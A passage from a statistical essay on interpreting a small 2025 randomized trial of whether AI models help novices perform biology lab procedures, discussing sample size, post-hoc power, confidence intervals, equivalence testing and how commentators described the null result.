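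The biostatistician Peter Bacchetti rejects the idea that a trial becomes worthwhile at some particular size, which he calls the "threshold myth". He and his colleagues argued in 2005 that each participant bears the same burden whether the trial is large or small, while each additional participant adds less information than the one before. They reasoned that a small trial therefore produces more knowledge per person, and its participants have no more reason to complain than those in a large one. Halpern and colleagues would answer that a little knowledge may be worth nothing if it is too uncertain to change what doctors do. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an inconclusive result has value.

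The burden on participants is a weaker objection in uplift studies than in medicine. Active Site paid its volunteers and gave them harmless materials, and nobody went without a treatment. The greater risk is to people outside the trial, if someone mistakes an inconclusive result for proof of safety, as SecureBio warns. Schulz and Grimes's condition about plain reporting addresses that risk. Their condition about publication is harder to meet, since some uplift studies will probably never be published.

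Combining results is also harder for uplift studies. Detecting a doubling from a base rate of 6.6% takes about 350 people per arm, or roughly five trials of Active Site's size, and by the time anyone had run five, they would have tested five generations of models. Changes in the models affect the control arms less. If several teams used the same tasks and rules, they could pool their control arms to get a much better estimate of the base rate, even though each team had tested a different model. A small trial can therefore help people design later trials even when it provides little evidence about AI.

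Bacchetti's claim of diminishing returns fits rare outcomes less well, at least if we measure a trial's value by its power. With success rates of 5% and 10%, Fisher's exact test reaches significance about 2% of the time with 20 people per arm and about 25% of the time with 88, so enrolling 4.4 times as many people raises power more than tenfold. Bacchetti would object that power is the wrong measure because it doesn't reflect how much a trial narrows the range of plausible effects. But a trial with 20 people per arm, with one success in one arm and two in the other, hardly narrows that range.

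In 2008, Bacchetti, McCulloch and Segal proposed choosing the sample size that minimises the total cost divided by the square root of the number of participants. If each extra participant costs the same, this means recruiting until total spending on participants equals the fixed costs. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. If $1.2 million of that was fixed, each of the 153 participants cost about $4,600, and the optimal sample under this rule would have been about 260 people. That is still too few to detect a doubling reliably, but the result suggests that a team that has already paid for a laboratory, staff and graders should usually recruit more people than the number given by an optimistic power calculation.

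## How to read a power figure computed after the results

Hong and colleagues recalculated the power of their trial once they knew how few people had finished. They report that, at the base rate they observed, it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Such figures have other uses, but they are a poor basis for interpreting the result. The trial would probably have detected a tripling of the odds, and it found nothing, but we can't safely infer from this that AI probably didn't triple them.

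### Checking the figures

With an observed base rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a success rate of 12.3% with AI, and an odds ratio of 3 means 17.4%. For 76 people per arm and a one-sided 5% test, the standard formula gives 33% power at an odds ratio of 2 and 66% at an odds ratio of 3, slightly less than the published figures.

Hong and colleagues don't name the test behind their calculation, but they have published their analysis code, so a reader can look for it there. The choice of test affects the calculated power. The last two rows of the table come from adding up the probabilities of all pairs of success counts that would be significant under each test.

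| Calculation | Power for an odds ratio of 2 | Power for an odds ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 36% | 73% |
| Standard formula | 33% | 66% |
| Two-proportion z-test, from the counts | 35% | 69% |
| Fisher's exact test, from the counts | 24% | 59% |

The team used Fisher's test for the primary outcome. With that test, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and the published figures slightly overstate its power.

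The base rate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 14.5%. The standard formula gives a power of 21% at the low end and 51% at the high end for an odds ratio of 2, and 42% and 88% for an odds ratio of 3. A single figure such as 73% therefore suggests more precision than the data support.

The calculation is more useful for planning. At a base rate of 6.6%, a trial needs about 440 people per arm for 90% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and about 150 for an odds ratio of 3.

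### Three calculations under one name

People use "post-hoc power" for at least three calculations, and much of the argument about it comes from confusing them. Observed power is the power the trial would have if the true effect equaled the effect seen in the data. The detectable effect is the effect size that the finished trial would have had, say, 90% power to find. Power for a chosen effect is calculated from an effect size chosen for reasons outside the data, with only the noise, or here the base rate, taken from the trial.

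| Calculation | What it takes from the results | Result for the Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Observed power | Success rates in both arms | About 2% |
| Detectable effect at 90% power | Success rate in the control arm | A rise from 6.6% to about 23%, a risk ratio of 3.5 |
| Power for a chosen effect | Success rate in the control arm | 33% for an odds ratio of 2, 66% for 3 |

The paper's 36% and 73% are the power to detect effects that Hong and colleagues chose, odds ratios of 2 and 3. The calculation doesn't use the number of people who succeeded with AI, so the best-known objection to post-hoc power, that it only repeats the p-value, doesn't apply to these figures.

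### Why observed power only repeats the p-value

That objection comes from Hoenig and Heisey's *The Abuse of Power* (2001), which supports it with a proof a few lines long. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after an experiment, and at least two of those journals asked for the calculations as a matter of policy.

Divide the observed effect by its standard error and call the result z. A one-sided test at the 5% level is significant when z is above 1.645. If the true effect is δ standard errors, z varies from one repetition of the trial to the next along a normal curve centred on δ, and the chance that it lands above 1.645 is

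power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. To get observed power, one puts the observed z in place of the unknown δ:

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

The p-value is 1 − Φ(z). The p-value and the observed power depend on the data only through z, so anyone who knows the p-value can calculate the observed power without seeing the trial data.

| One-sided p-value | Observed power |
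|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.64 (Active Site, z-test) | 2% |

A result exactly on the threshold has an observed power of 50%, because half of the repetitions would land above the threshold and half below. With this test, a non-significant result can't have an observed power above 50%, so its observed power is never high enough to suggest that the effect is probably absent. Low observed power doesn't show that a trial was too small either, since even a huge trial will have low observed power if the observed effect is close to zero.

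In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, so z is about −0.36. Observed power is calculated as if that small deficit were the true effect. The result, 2%, isn't useful because it is the chance of finding a significant benefit if AI slightly lowers the success rate.

### The paradox, and how far it reaches

Hoenig and Heisey also showed that observed power leads to backwards conclusions about nonsignificant results. Suppose two trials both miss significance, one with a p-value of 0.06 and an observed power of 46%, the other with a p-value of 0.40 and an observed power of 8%. The first trial has more evidence for an effect because its p-value is lower. People who rely on observed power would conclude the opposite, reasoning that the first trial had a better chance of finding an effect, so its failure to find one is stronger evidence of no effect.

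They apply the same argument to detectable effects and to power for a chosen effect. In a hypothetical example, two uplift trials each find a gain of 5 percentage points, with standard errors of 4 and 10 points. For a chosen gain of 15 points, the more precise trial had 98% power and the other had 44%. Its detectable effect is also smaller, at 12 points instead of 29. Judged by these figures, the more precise trial is better evidence that AI has no effect. Yet its p-value is lower, at 0.11 instead of 0.31, which indicates stronger evidence against no effect.

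This version of the paradox seems less damaging. The precise trial is stronger evidence against an effect of exactly zero and also against a gain of 15 points, and these claims don't conflict. Its 95% confidence interval, from −3 to 13 points, excludes 15, while the imprecise trial's interval, from −15 to 25, includes it. Someone who says "no effect" and means "no effect large enough to matter" is right to prefer the precise trial, but it is a mistake to argue for this using power when the confidence interval shows it directly.

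Hoenig and Heisey's stronger objection is that power for a chosen effect doesn't depend on what the trial found. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who popularised power analysis, argued that if a study has 90% power for some effect and finds nothing significant, one can conclude that the true effect is smaller, with a 10% risk of error. Hoenig and Heisey reply that this risk stays at 10% whatever the data. In their example, the observed mean is 2 and the standard error is 1.0255, which just misses significance in a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data don't reject a true mean of 4. But the test had 97.4% power against a mean of 4, so by Cohen's reasoning we should conclude that the true mean is below 4.

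The Active Site trial shows the same thing. It had five successes in the control arm and four in the AI arm, a difference that was not significant by Fisher's test. Twelve successes in the AI arm would not have been significant either, and power for an odds ratio of 3 is the same in both cases. But the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62 with four successes, and would have run from about 0.9 to 6 with 12. An odds ratio of 3 is just outside the first interval and would have been comfortably inside the second.

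### The case for calculating power afterwards

In 2018 a group of surgeons, Bababekov and colleagues, proposed in *Annals of Surgery* that two widely used reporting guidelines should ask researchers to calculate their study's power after the data are in, using the sample size and the observed effect, and to disclose it even if it is below 80%. They argued, sensibly, that surgeons can rarely recruit enough patients for 80% power and that readers ought to know how uncertain the results are.

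In a reply to the journal, Gelman (2018) agreed with those aims and added that demanding 80% power encourages researchers to exaggerate the effects they plan for. He objected to calculating power from the observed effect, which is so noisy in small studies that the resulting estimate can be terrible, and is usually too high when the result is significant. In the Active Site design, for example, true power is 24% if the odds ratio is 2, but any trial that reached significance would have an observed power of about 50% or more. The surgeons stood by their proposal in a published response, and the exchange continued into 2019.

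Gelman thinks it is fine to estimate power after the data have come in, provided the assumed effect has a scientific basis and doesn't come from the study itself. Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues (2024) take much the same view in *Power to Detect What?*. They want to name each calculation after the quantity it produces and drop the label "post-hoc power", because calculations that share the label also share the bad reputation of observed power, even when they don't deserve it. For completed studies they slightly prefer the detectable effect, since people who disagree about which effect to assume can still discuss whether the detectable one is realistic. The Active Site trial's design could reliably detect only a rise from 6.6% to about 23% or more, whereas the superforecasters had expected 16% with AI.

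*The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations*, a May 2026 post on Replication Index by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, defends these calculations more combatively. He points out that a study's true power depends on the true effect, the sample size and the test, none of which changes when the results arrive. An exact repeat of a study therefore has the same power as the original, so it is inconsistent to let researchers use an estimated effect to plan the repeat but not to judge the original.

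Schimmack illustrates this with an example from McShane and Böckenholt, two critics of post-hoc power. A study with groups of 52 and 74 people found a standardised effect of 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.80. Its estimated power is 65%, but the data are compatible with power anywhere from 6% to 99%. The critics take such a range as proof that the estimate is worthless. Yet they also recommend planning from an estimate of this kind, after shrinking it slightly, and Schimmack calculates that the power of the study they would plan is just as uncertain.

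Schimmack is right that calculating power from a noisy estimate is no sounder before a trial than after it. Pilots of ten people go wrong for this reason. But a planner has no results yet and has to put some number into the formula, whereas someone reading a finished trial has the confidence interval. Schimmack advises giving power estimates an interval too. For the Active Site trial, with the base rate held at 6.6%, observed power would run from almost zero to about 65%. Those limits are the interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, converted into units that are harder to interpret.

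In the Replication Index post, Schimmack concedes to Hoenig and Heisey that, for a single non-significant result, observed power recycles the p-value and can't tell a missed effect from an absent one. He is mainly interested in sets of studies. If five studies each had a 30% chance of a significant result, all five would succeed only about one time in 400, so a paper reporting five successes has probably left some failures out. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also see some sense in using observed power this way, though they note that critics doubt the statistical assumptions. Too few uplift trials have been published to try this now, but it could become relevant if developers published long runs of small trials that all produced the result the developers wanted.

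### What the confidence interval rules out

The Active Site trial's results rule out its planned difference but not its planned risk ratio, because the interval for the risk ratio extends up to 2.62. The post-hoc calculation uses odds ratios, which must be converted to risk ratios before they can be compared with that limit. At a base rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 is equivalent to a risk ratio of 1.88, which the data don't rule out. An odds ratio of 3 is equivalent to a risk ratio of 2.65, which is just above the limit, so the data narrowly rule it out.

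The interval provides rather more information about an odds ratio of 3 than power alone does, because it reflects the fact that the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm, as well as the lack of significance. By the standard formula, a trial would miss an odds ratio of 3 about one time in three, and Fisher's test would miss it about four times in ten. Someone who reasoned from power alone would therefore conclude that the trial provides very little information about such an effect.

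Some values inside an interval fit the data better than others. Here, a risk ratio of 1.3 fits well and a doubling fits poorly. If AI doubled the success rate, a result at least this unfavourable to AI would occur only about 7% of the time, using the same approximation as the published interval. For the planned ratio of 2.15, the figure is a little over 5%. But there were only nine successes in total, so the poor fit is weak grounds for ruling out either ratio.

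### Testing whether an effect is negligible

Hoenig and Heisey recommend equivalence testing for anyone who wants to show that an effect is small. In an ordinary test, researchers assume no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they assume that the effect is at least as large as some margin and look for evidence that it is smaller. A small, noisy trial will therefore usually fail to show equivalence, instead of appearing to show safety by default.

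The procedure has three steps.

1. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect.
3. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, they conclude at the 5% level that the effect is negligible.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the effect is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower margin. A safety team that cares only about AI making people more capable needs just the upper test.

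The answer for the Active Site trial depends on the margin. With the 15-percentage-point margin that METR uses as an example, the trial passes easily, because even the 95% interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points. The trial fails if the margin is a doubling of the success rate, because the 90% interval for the risk ratio extends to about 2.2. These are only illustrations, since the team set no margin in advance, and anyone who chooses one after seeing the interval can get either answer.

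Some people call an effect negligible if the result is non-significant and the trial had high power to detect an effect that matters. The flaw in this rule is that the larger the trial, the closer to zero the observed difference must be to pass. Suppose a trial with 100,000 people per arm found success rates of 6.6% and 6.9%. The difference is significant, so under this rule nobody could call it negligible, even though the 95% interval ends at about half a percentage point. An equivalence test avoids this problem, because a more precise estimate makes it easier to show that a small effect is small.

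Such tests need large samples when successes are rare. If the base rate is 6.6% and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 540 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling, compared with about 350 to detect a real doubling. Developers should therefore plan a larger trial if they want evidence of safety than if they want to find out whether there is a problem.

### Significant results from weak trials

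Low power is also a reason for caution when a small trial does find a significant effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, showed that significant results from low-powered studies tend to exaggerate the effect and can even get its direction wrong. A small trial can reach significance only if the observed effect is large, so when the true effect is modest, only estimates that chance has inflated will be significant.

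In the Active Site design, for example, with five successes in the control arm, the result would have been significant only with 13 or more in the AI arm, a risk ratio of at least 2.6. If the true odds ratio is 2, AI raises success from 6.6% to 12.3%, a gain of 5.8 percentage points. About a quarter of such trials would be significant by Fisher's test, and their average gain would be about 12 points, twice the true one. Every significant result would overstate the risk ratio unless at least 12 people in the control arm succeeded, which would almost never happen.

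If Active Site had been lucky, it would probably have published an uplift about double the real one, and another team might have planned a trial around that number. The small trials in developers' system cards carry the same risk. When a trial with six people in one group and 12 in another shows a significant benefit, the benefit may well be real, but its measured size is probably too large.

Trials with low power also produce a higher proportion of false positives among their significant results. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues imagine 100 possible effects, of which 30 are real. At 12% power, researchers would detect three or four of the real ones, and a 5% test would wrongly flag three or four of the other 70, so nearly half of the significant results would be false. At 80% power, there would be 24 true findings for the same number of false ones. These numbers suggest that a significant result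 from a tiny study is less trustworthy than one from a larger study, although some readers find it more impressive because they think an effect must be strong to show up under such conditions. How much this matters depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand. If half of the tested effects were real, about 6% of significant results would be false at 80% power, and a third would be false at 10% power.

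A confidence interval doesn't correct for the luck that can inflate a significant estimate. To judge this risk, a reader can check the trial's power to detect an effect size that seemed plausible before the trial. If that power was 24%, the reader should expect the true effect to be a good deal smaller than the estimate.

### How people have described the trial

Hong and colleagues describe the result more carefully in some places than in others. In the abstract, they say that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is fair if "substantially" refers to percentage points but too strong if it refers to ratios, since the data don't exclude a doubling. In the discussion, they say more cautiously that low event rates in both arms "limit informativeness". They also write that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance". That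 claim has some support, since the difference in how long people took to succeed was significant (p = 0.02), but it needs qualification because the main comparison of success rates for that task was not.

They also say their results exclude uplift of more than 2.6 times. This limit comes from the pooled model and applies to a typical single task. By coincidence, the confidence interval for the whole core sequence ends at almost exactly the same number. A reader who confuses the two may think the separate tests agree more closely than they do.

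Active Site tells general readers that the data suggest "with some confidence" that the models didn't have a large effect, and that measuring the effect precisely would take a larger sample. It adds that with so few people succeeding, one or two lucky participants could change the result. This is about as accurate as a short summary can be, though "large" has to mean something like a tripling of the success rate, or a gain of more than seven percentage points.

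In METR's account, one of the people who ran the trial calls the result "very informative". The trial was underpowered and its result was not significant, but the reasons given hold up because they don't depend on the difference between the arms. The trial measured the base rate, and it showed that few beginners succeed even with AI. The confidence interval for the AI arm ends at 12.6%, less than half the median forecast of 27%. Someone worried about how many untrained people could do this work with a mid-2025 model therefore has good reason to worry less.

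According to the account, a trial may underestimate what a model could do in practice. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the AI well. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. Other people might build tools around a model that make it more useful. A larger sample would not remove these doubts, and confidence intervals and power figures do not reflect them.

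Parry and colleagues also report that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged notably once they knew the result and had seen one another's forecasts. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the trial, because people often move towards the group when they see what others think. The forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial is evidence against an effect that large, since a risk ratio of five is well outside its interval.

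Other commentators have gone straight to explaining why AI didn't help. The essay *From Protocol to Pipette* acknowledges that the results are uncertain, but then refers to the laboratory barriers that the trial documented. The trial did document barriers, in that more than nine in ten people failed in both arms, but it did not establish that AI leaves those barriers in place. If AI had raised the success rate from 4% to 8%, most people would still have failed, and a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference.

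Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took the result as confirmation that hands-on know-how is essential, and others as a sign that mid-2025 models were not yet good enough. Both interpretations assume that there was no uplift, as does the title of the reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, but the trial didn't establish that. The transcripts are still valuable because they show that the models gave wrong advice about which DNA fragments to use, a finding that doesn't depend on any significance test. That wrong advice is a reason to expect that AI had only a small effect on cloning. The results from the nine people who finished the whole sequence could not provide such a reason.

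The transcripts are also the better guide to newer models. Every figure from the trial, including the confidence interval, describes models available in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much worse than 2026 models at handling the badly written prompts that beginners tend to write. A risk ratio of 3 may be just outside the interval for the models the participants used, but that is no evidence against the same ratio for the models beginners can use today.
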